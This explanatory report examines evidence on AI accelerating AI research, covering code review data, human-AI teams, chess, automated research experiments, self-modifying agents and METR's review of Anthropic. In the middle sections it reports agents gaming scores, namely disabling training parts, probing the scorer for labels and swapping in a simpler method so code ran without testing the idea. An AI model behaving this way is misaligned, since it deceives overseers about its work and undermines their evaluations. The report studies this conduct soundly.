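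The company's human reviewers could not keep up, as the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only 50%. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to about 20%, and about half received a human approval with no comment.

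Reviewers who approve code without commenting may have read it, but such approvals are how a company could drift toward becoming one of Licklider's humanly extended machines. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse. That figure would not capture slower damage, such as code that nobody understands any more.

In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, and between 13% and 23% let it write review comments on its own. Interviews suggest that reviewers are adopting AI because the number of pull requests is growing.

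A merged change is still only part of a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared each adopter of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. They studied tools that complete code as a person types, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The first kind raised the number of commits, which are saved bundles of changes, by about 40%. Adding the second brought the increase to 140%, and adding the third brought it to 180%. The increase was much smaller for finished software:

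| What a developer produces | Output with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Released versions | 1.3 times |

The last figure covers only the first two kinds of tool, because agents working alone could not release software. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store. But new apps as a group get no more use in their first three months than new apps did before. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people need more time to find the good ones.

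Developers may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would make the tool seem to raise their output even if it had no effect. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Commits rose by a lasting 23% after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, though Docker may have caused some of that rise. Even if busy periods caused all of it, an effect of that size would not explain most of the 109% rise after developers adopted agents that work alongside them.

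### Why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by describing production as a chain of stages, each of which combines the previous stage's output with new effort, such as reviewing, testing or deciding what belongs in a release. If that effort comes from people and does not grow, extra code piles up waiting for them.

How quickly it piles up depends on the elasticity of substitution, the measure Whitfill and Wu used for researchers and computing power. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the effort at the next, so extra code does little to make up for a shortage of review. Suppose that, at the start, 1% more code would raise the number of finished features by 0.5%. With no extra human effort, doubling the code would then give 21% more features. Even an infinite amount of code would give only 26% more than at the start,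 so about four-fifths of the possible gain comes from the first doubling.

A tool therefore helps more if it works near the end of the chain. Code completion speeds up only the typing, and the code still has to go through every later stage. When an agent prepares a whole pull request, fewer stages remain. A tool that was moderately good at deciding what to release might add more finished software than one that wrote code a hundred times faster.

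The calculation holds human effort at the later stages fixed, but a developer who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing, and the company that He and colleagues studied handed much of its reviewing to AI. The bottleneck therefore moves as people reorganise their work. AI also tends to write longer code, so part of the 17-fold increase in lines may be padding, although padding cannot explain why pull requests rose so much more than releases.

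In AI research, too, experiments and decisions about their results come between the code and a better model, so a large increase in code at an AI company should produce a smaller increase in research.

### Practice or better models

Both studies found that the benefit of AI agents grew over time, but they explain this growth differently. He and colleagues associate it with practice, because a developer's output rose with her accumulated use. However, they could not separate the effect of practice from that of better models, which were released while everyone's use was increasing.

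Demirer and colleagues made a better comparison by looking at developers who adopted a tool within three weeks of its release. The benefit did not grow for early users of GitHub's code completion, whose underlying model barely changed in the months studied. It rose sharply for early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. If practice were the main cause, both groups should have improved, although there may be more to learn about working with an agent than about accepting suggested code.

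The loop in which AI improves AI depends on each new model making its users more productive. That will happen if the gains come mostly from better models. If they come mostly from practice, they will level off once people have learned to use the tools, and productivity figures collected over time would make the loop look stronger than it is.

### When two heads are worse than one

None of these studies compares a person using AI with an AI working alone, so they can't show whether the person still adds anything. Researchers have made that comparison many times outside programming.

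*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is fairly small but statistically significant. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), combinations did 0.46 standard deviations better than the human alone when the human was the stronger partner, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

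A person working with a good AI system can do worse than the system would alone, because she has to know when to accept its answer. Suppose an AI system classifies 100 scans as healthy or diseased and gets 90 right, while a doctor working alone would get 70 right. The doctor accepts the system's answer on 85 scans and overrules it on the other 15. If she is right on five of those and wrong on ten, the pair gets 85 right, which is much better than she would have done alone but worse than the system.

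Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study in which a highly capable AI tool did not measurably improve radiologists' assessments. The radiologists took the tool's assessments into account but gave them too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated the tool's assessments as independent evidence, although both were often based on the same information. Agreement between them was therefore less convincing than agreement between two separate tests would be.

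Most of the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues collected used older systems that classify or predict, so they may be a poor guide to working with a chatbot. Results also varied widely between experiments. MIT Sloan reports that combinations of people and AI did better than the overall average on tasks that involve creating content, such as writing. In such tasks a person can keep the good parts of a draft and replace the rest, which isn't possible when a doctor has to answer yes or no.

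*AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates this work, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. Human-AI combinations still perform worse than the better of the two alone, now by 0.35 standard deviations. The confidence intervals for the old and new estimates overlap, so this does not show that combinations have got worse, but there is no sign that newer AI has closed the gap.

People and AI tools can still do better together than either does without the other. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed stock in three simulated scenarios with the help of a conventional algorithm, and some also received advice from a language model. Those who received the advice scored about 10% higher than either people with only the algorithm or the language model with the algorithm but no person, whichever did better. The result is clear, but it covers only one kind of decision and three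 scenarios.

AI tends to help people with tasks they do better than it does. Once AI is clearly better at a task, people's corrections tend to make the result worse, unless they learn to make fewer of them. If this pattern also holds as AI improves, partnership would end one task at a time. Most of these experiments measure only a single moment, so they cannot show how long partnership stays useful.

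### Chess teams

In May 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. The following year Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both players could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. Because both players could use a computer to check tactics, Kasparov's greater skill at calculation mattered less.

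In 2005 the website Playchess held a freestyle tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Strong players with ordinary laptops beat Hydra, a chess supercomputer that played alone. The winners, two American amateurs named Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three computers at once and beat grandmasters who also had computers. Their skill was in knowing what to ask the programs, noticing when the programs gave different answers and deciding which one to trust.

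Teams still had an advantage in 2014, when they won 53 games in a freestyle tournament and computers playing alone won 42. Few such tournaments were held after that, so nobody knows exactly when the advantage ended. But chess programs kept improving, and by the late 2010s a person could rarely find a better move than the best program. The leading programs are now rated several hundred points above any human. A player rated 600 points below an opponent can expect to score about 3% of the available points. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers, nearly every game is a draw.

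Human help remained useful for at least 17 years after a computer beat the world chess champion, close to the 15 years Licklider suggested for his interim. The amateurs' win also suggests that the best partner for a machine need not be the person who is best at the task. An AI company's most useful researcher may be someone good at spotting when an agent has gone wrong, even if she is not the company's best programmer.

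The 17 years are a poor guide to how long the same period will last in research. Chess has fixed rules and an undisputed result, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every game. People may stop being useful much sooner in work that a computer can also test, such as making a program faster, than in work without such a test. A researcher also has to choose a question, and it may take years to find out whether it was a good one. Freestyle chess provides no evidence about this part of the work, because the rules of chess already define what counts as winning.

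Chess shows how to recognise the end of the transitional stage. Tournament organisers let teams of people and computers play against unaided computers and counted the wins. A company could run much the same test by letting people overrule its AI on randomly chosen projects and comparing the results with those of its other projects.

### How people divide the work in practice

If AI were overtaking people on more tasks, one might expect users to hand over more of those tasks. Anthropic's Economic Index gives some evidence on this by distinguishing augmentation from automation.

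In the first report, in February 2025, augmentation made up 57% of conversations and automation 43%. By September 2025, automation was slightly ahead, at 49% to 47%, mainly because more users gave Claude a whole task with little further discussion. In the January 2026 report, augmentation led again, at 52% to 45%. The September report also found that automation made up 77% of use among businesses that connect their own programs to Claude.

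The figures for the app therefore show no steady move from augmentation to automation. The division of work may still have changed. Programmers who move from the app to a coding agent take their most automated work with them, so augmentation makes up a larger share of the remaining conversations. The index also counts conversations rather than the amount of work in them, so a request to fix one sentence counts as much as a request to write a whole program.

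## Experiments in which AI systems do the research

In an experiment, researchers decide beforehand what to leave to the AI, so the results can show whether Claude could have done the work without the user, which a count of conversations cannot show. The easiest experiments for an AI system give it a goal and an automatic score, and the hardest give it only a question.

### A fixed goal and a fixed score

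Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives that model some code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

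Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a real-world training speedup, because the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. The comparison with people is also incomplete, because a person reaches 4 in a working day and a team with a month might get much further. The rise from 3 to 52 is more informative, since both models did the same task.

METR tried agents on a similar task, the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had already made most of the easy improvements. In this public contest, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR (2026) estimates very roughly that a further 1% reduction now takes about 16 hours of human labour, costing $2,500. Most of that time goes on ideas that fail.

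METR uses this estimate to calculate an agent's expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people become better value than the agent. Suppose an agent finds a 1% speedup for $500 and then nothing more, however much it spends. People would find only a 0.2% speedup for $500, but they would match the agent at $2,500 and beat it on larger budgets, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $2,500. In a companion note, METR says that a plain score is good enough on tasks where extra spending hardly changes the result.

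The agents started from the record of March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could go into the project, but that most only adjusted settings. The agents also tried to cheat several times, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

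METR did not test Mythos Preview, so part of the difference between 52-fold and 1.5% may come from the models. Much of it probably comes from the speedrun's starting code, which volunteers had already made more than 20 times as fast, leaving fewer easy improvements to find, as in Thorstad's fishing pond analogy. Engineers have presumably worked on the training code at an AI company for years too, so it may resemble the speedrun more than Anthropic's test.

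METR's human baseline is weak because it relies on interviews with two contributors and on estimates by an AI model. The agents may also do better with a different approach. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a large-scale automated search on the NanoGPT speedrun by the company Prime Intellect, which reports that its agents beat its human baseline.

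### A fixed problem and open methods

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study this problem by using a small model in place of the human supervisors. The small model labels a set of examples, and a larger model trains on those labels, including the wrong ones. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find training methods that would make the larger model much better than the small one.

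The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, and the larger model would get 80% after training on correct labels, a method that brings the larger model to 75% recovers three-quarters of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and recovered 97%. The copies worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

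Some of the agents' methods are simple. In one, the larger model trains first on the half of the examples its teacher is most confident about, then on all of them. This recovered 68% of the gap. The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

People built the datasets and the score and put a lot of effort into removing shortcuts, although Anthropic writes that their only meaningful role was setting the direction. People also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without the different starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the two researchers. But telling the agents how to proceed made their results worse.

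The 97% probably overstates the agents' performance. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever happened to score well on the test data, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. On new data, a fairer test, the best method recovered 94% of the gap on maths problems and 47% on coding problems, which was still twice the human result. The second-best method recovered 75% on maths but made the coding results worse.

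The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method added half a point, which could easily be noise. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had recovered 78% of the gap, so the best methods may remain untested at that scale. For AI to speed up its own development, its methods have to work on large models. The agents had worked with models of 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues' results give some reason to expect trouble when methods move from small models to large ones.

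The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On the maths problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right and told the larger model to choose it, which made the teacher unnecessary. Agents extracted correct labels from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but the agents kept finding new tricks even as the researchers added patches.

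Anthropic says the problem it chose was unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective measure of success. In a later experiment, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception. People had again supplied the measure of success.

### Systems that change their own parts

The agents in these experiments worked on other models. Some systems apply the same trial and error to themselves, but only to some of their parts.

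In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent from a language model and surrounding code that contains the agent's tools, instructions and working procedures. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from its archive. That agent analysed logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The system then scored the new version on a benchmark and archived any version that could still edit code. The name refers to a theoretical machine that would change itself only after proving that the change was beneficial, a requirement that Zhang and colleagues replaced with testing.

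The score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, rose from 20% to 50%. That was notable in 2025, but models have since saturated the benchmark. The more lasting result is that a version in which the original agent made all the changes did worse, which suggests that the agents had become better at improving agents. This comparison is weaker evidence than the swap test that Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe, because the two processes were soon modifying different agents.

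*Darwin Gödel Machine* has had several successors. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the success of whole lines of descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while it works on a task. *FreeEvolve* (2026) gives an agent control of the search process, which Zhang and colleagues had kept fixed. The agent runs its own improvement campaign and learns from the outcome how to run the next one. FreeEvolve matched or beat hand-designed processes in four environments, though Claude models filled every role, including judge.

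Other systems change how a model is trained. *EvoTrainer* (2026) describes one that revises both the training and the tools for diagnosing it. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues at Amazon (2026) had agents do the later rounds of training for a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model. Eight agents at a time edited the training code and data, over four rounds and several weeks. The model was entered in a public contest on logic puzzles, where it scored 0.86, against 0.87 for the top human entry, and ranked eighth of about 4,000. The recipe that people had given the agents already scored 0.80.

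| Work | What the system changes | What people fix |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The agent's own tools, instructions and procedures | The language model, the search process and the benchmark |
| *FreeEvolve* | The code around a model, and the process for improving that code | The choice of language models |
| *EvoTrainer* | The training of a model, and the tools for diagnosing it | The initial workspace; they also approve costly runs |
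| Shi and colleagues | Training code, training data and the search plan for the next round | The starting model and recipe, the evaluation and the rules of the search |

Shi and colleagues put more weight on what happened between the third and fourth rounds. In the third, the agents raised the score on an internal test from 0.84 to 0.93, but the contest score rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. The system then began looking for changes that would help in the contest even if they lowered the internal score. In the fourth round, the internal score fell to 0.89 and the contest score reached 0.86.

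Shi and colleagues regard this as discovery because the system revised what it counted as evidence. That seems too generous, because the system was applying a principle that people had supplied. The fixed rules already made the contest score authoritative and required the system to watch the gap between the two scores. The change of plan was still useful, and a careless researcher might have missed it, but it happened in a single campaign and the last gain was 0.01.

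The improved model did not become one of the agents in the next round, so the loop was not closed. The agents were therefore no better at training models at the end than at the start, except that they had a better search plan.

### Choosing the next step

In all the experiments so far, a score showed the agents whether they were making progress. Researchers usually have to judge that for themselves, and Anthropic tried to measure how well Claude does it. It looked at sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a model did badly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track.

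Several models saw a research session only up to a certain point and suggested what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It favored the model's suggestion 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Every one of these moments is a known human mistake, so the comparison does not show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers. Suppose two researchers each choose well 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Each will have chosen well in 70% of the moments when the other chose badly. A model could therefore choose better than the researchers in 64% of such moments while being no better overall, or somewhat worse.

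Anthropic says this is not a like-for-like comparison. It ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. This sample is biased the other way, against the models, because it compares them with people at their best.

How often the model would have the better suggestion overall depends on how often researchers go wrong. If they go wrong at one moment in five, and the other four resemble Anthropic's second set, the model's suggestion would be better about 29% of the time. It would be better more than half the time only if researchers went wrong at more than about two-thirds of moments. This calculation is crude, because many ordinary moments must fall between the two sets.

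The improvement from 51% to 64% is better evidence, since both models faced the same moments. The difference is about 17 of the 129 moments, more than chance would usually produce. But the judge was also a Claude model, and it could see what the researcher's choice had led to, while the models' suggestions had no results to see because nobody carried them out.

The test also did not require the model to recognise when to reconsider, a difficult part of the job, because someone had already found the point where the work was going wrong.

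### Open-ended research

Kirgis and colleagues took one research question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An AI agent tried to answer each question, and researchers who wrote the papers graded the result as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

Other teams have submitted AI-written papers to ordinary blind review, which is a noisy test. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. A company can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that get in.

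The first question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The second was how to detect shifts in the data given to a model that works with tables. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model and a separate budget for experiments. It could search the web, start other agents and ask AI reviewers for comments.

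The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty computer setups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

Yet both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to the ones they had started with themselves, but the agents' work on those ideas was much worse. The persona agent had planned to spend up to 48 hours exploring three methods, but it settled on the first after five hours. The other agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours, on the basis of small tests. It had about 110 hours left when it ran out of approaches, but it wrote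 a paper arguing that the kind of signal it was looking for did not exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

The agents responded to negative reviews by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. They gave too much weight to the one reviewing tool that rated their early drafts favorably. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

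To check whether a different model would do better, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. The model found a more realistic dataset but otherwise failed in much the same way. It also spent its whole $3,000 budget in a little over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing its best one properly.

Two questions are a small sample. The graders also had their own answers in mind and knew that an AI had written the papers, so they may have marked down approaches unlike theirs. But that would not explain why agents ignored the page limit or tested their ideas on a few hand-picked examples. The original authors worked for months on their papers, but the agents left half their money unspent, so they were not obviously short of resources. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan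 to test some of them.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, also let their system propose the ideas. It ran on models from 2025 and combined pairs of existing papers into new proposals. People chose four to pursue after asking some of the original papers' authors whether the proposals were any good. Three failed. In one, the training code timed out after 1% of the planned steps, so the agent replaced the new method with a simpler standard one. The code could then run, but it no longer tested the idea.

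The fourth attempt became a paper on why one method of detecting attacks on chatbots does not work. Agents4Science, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted it as one of 48 papers from 254 submissions. Trehan and Chopra rated the writing as at least 95% AI-generated, but they also describe two rounds of editing with Claude, one to tone down overoptimistic claims. People had also stopped most of the failed experiments.

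Some of the faults they report, such as insisting on outdated software libraries, are probably less common in newer models, given how well Kirgis and colleagues' agents handled the engineering. Both studies report poor experimental design by the AI systems.

### The tasks left to people

Agents do best when someone has already defined what counts as an improvement. When given a score to maximize, they exploit its flaws, so people have to choose a good score and watch for cheating. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no numerical target, and they reported their weak results honestly but did not respond to them effectively. People still have to decide which question is worth asking, when to abandon an approach and whether the answer matters.

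AI might take over some of the judging first. In Kirgis and colleagues' main experiment, the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. If such reviewers can tell good research from bad, companies could use their verdicts to train AI systems to do better research. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't distinguish a discerning reviewer from one that rejects everything.

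How much the remaining human tasks slow AI progress depends on how often they are needed. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are rare, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended. If Anthropic is right, agents that would fail as independent researchers could still do most of the work that advances AI.

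Anthropic has a clear interest in that conclusion, since it sells Claude. It ran the training-code test, the study of weak supervisors and the test of next steps. Shi and colleagues work for Amazon, which also sells AI services, though their score came from an outside contest. Some of the *Darwin Gödel Machine* team worked at Sakana AI. METR does not sell models. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that they lean the other way, since some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

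The optimists and the sceptics also set different tasks, so their results could differ without bias. Findings that went against a group's own interests or expectations deserve extra weight. For Anthropic, those are the 20% on strong human moves and the failed transfer to Sonnet 4. For Kirgis and colleagues, it is that the agents needed almost no help with the engineering.

Letting sceptics test the strongest models would help most. Kirgis and colleagues could not use Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research, but they are seeking access for future experiments.

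## Records from inside AI companies

AI companies have records of who writes their code, how often staff correct an AI agent and how quickly new models improve. Outsiders see only what the companies release. Anthropic published several of these figures in 2026 and let METR examine records it would not publish.

### Who writes the code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before February 2025, when the company released an early version of Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have publicly cited 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code.

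The 80% figure is, if anything, a slight undercount. Anthropic's system for tracing lines to their author has gaps, and some of the lines it does not credit to Claude came from programs that generate code automatically. The figure's bigger weakness is that whoever wrote a line may not have decided what it should do. An engineer who describes a feature in detail, rejects Claude's first two attempts and accepts the third has written no code, but the feature may be mostly her idea.

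The lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude started running code, and climbed faster in 2026 when models could work alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. The company doesn't reward people for lines of code, so they have little reason to pad their work. But AI tends to write longer code, and among the developers Demirer and colleagues studied, a 17-fold increase in lines came with only 1.3 times as many releases.

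The eightfold figure is a flawed count, but it can still rule some things out. Kwa, who infers from it that Anthropic's researchers have more than doubled their output, considers what would happen if the rest of the job were a strict bottleneck. Suppose an engineer used to spend half her time coding and half on other work, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works, and each line of code requires a fixed amount of that other work. If coding took no time at all, she could spend her whole day on the other work, but she would produce at most twice as many lines, not eight times as many.

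So at least one of these assumptions is wrong. AI may also have sped up the other half of the job, which would support a large gain. Alternatively, people may now put less thought into each line of code. A team that used to argue about ten product ideas and build two might now build all ten and still find only one worth keeping. It would write five times as much code without producing more good products. Kwa presents the argument as his own opinion and notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

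Some of the extra work is valuable but hard to measure. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have been done, so the company gained a more reliable product at a much lower cost than was once possible, rather than saving four years of salary.

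Anthropic also tracks how often Claude finishes a job without help. Another copy of Claude reads records of coding sessions and counts a session as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted and needed no correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In one such task, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two or three days.

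This measure is more relevant than a count of lines, but it also has problems. Staff may give Claude different tasks as it improves, so the May sessions might not be comparable with those from the previous autumn. If nobody notices a mistake, the record contains no correction, and the judge might miss it too.

Human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes before anyone merges them. Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website. Staff also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Both bottlenecks suggest that Anthropic's research has sped up by much less than its coding.

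### Polls of the staff

The fourfold uplift that Cunningham and colleagues used comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording should exclude work such as a dashboard that someone built only because it had become easy. It doesn't help people estimate how long the same project would take without AI, which the programmers in METR's first trial misjudged. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

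In October 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, that was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

The March and October figures are not comparable enough to show that uplift tripled. The October figure comes from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat program, where people voted by adding an emoji to a message. Voting took seconds, and anyone could see how colleagues had voted. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. The October figure is also an average, while the March figure is a median. If nine people answer 4 and one answers 84, the median is 4 and the average is 12.

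METR had already criticised a different Anthropic survey, about how staff used Claude. Anthropic had cited that survey in a February 2026 report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing, and found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

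In that report, Anthropic was trying to show that its model could *not* do something. A high figure for uplift helps Anthropic sell Claude but makes it harder to show that its models are below a danger threshold.

### The automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it does most of it under human supervision (AL4 on the scale from AL0 to AL5). The share of work that Claude led rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. In August, Claude at least "collaborated" on more than 90% of the work, and none of the work was fully autonomous.

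Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A Claude model might rate Claude too favorably, or miss decisions that researchers made in person. The rise from February to August is more reliable than either figure alone if the same model rated both months by the same rules.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26% is a share of working time, and that part now takes no time while the rest takes as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speedup would have to come mostly from work that people still lead with Claude's help. A company could therefore gain a great deal from AI well before AI leads most of its research.

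### METR's assessment

METR's assessment is the most useful evidence so far on whether Anthropic's models are improving faster, because neither the index nor the polls show this. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, says the company began the process earlier in 2026 because it expected progress to keep accelerating. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement. METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November.

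The AI blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of its access to Anthropic. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency, and figures on staff numbers, training and spending on AI agents. It read internal documents about research that AI had done on its own, and interviewed about 15 key employees. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the speedup in AI R&D helped throughout. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

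METR's main conclusion is that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most, but not all, of the team agreed on the doubling.

#### Where the doubling comes from

The public evidence is mainly a trend in benchmark scores. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR calls the AECI, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old rate, the past year's progress would have taken about two years.

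This result depends heavily on three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. METR knows them only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Its analysis dates unreleased models from the day most Anthropic employees could use them. An earlier Anthropic estimate, in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

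The newer models make a lasting speedup in progress more plausible. The released models alone could also fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old speed. A single jump would leave Anthropic some months ahead of the old trend, while a lasting speedup would widen that lead every month.

The size of the change is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the interval covers only errors in each model's score. The score has no natural unit, so the number of points a model gains when it goes from solving easy problems to solving hard ones depends on how much harder researchers assume the second set is. Under other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

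The result also depends on where one splits the trend. Anthropic had earlier estimated that growth was 1.86 times as fast after Claude Opus 4.5 as before it. Moving the split to Claude Opus 4.6, released a few months later, raised the figure to 4.28, because the second period then contained little except the jump to Mythos Preview. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, as METR thinks possible, a return to normal would also look like acceleration.

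All of this concerns tasks with a clear goal and an easily checked result, which are also the tasks where AI agents did best in experiments. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no trouble with the engineering but still wrote two papers that failed. A model's score on such an index could therefore rise quickly while its judgement about research improved slowly.

#### How much of it is due to AI

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though it calls this estimate subjective and very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. Anthropic staff disagree about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup.

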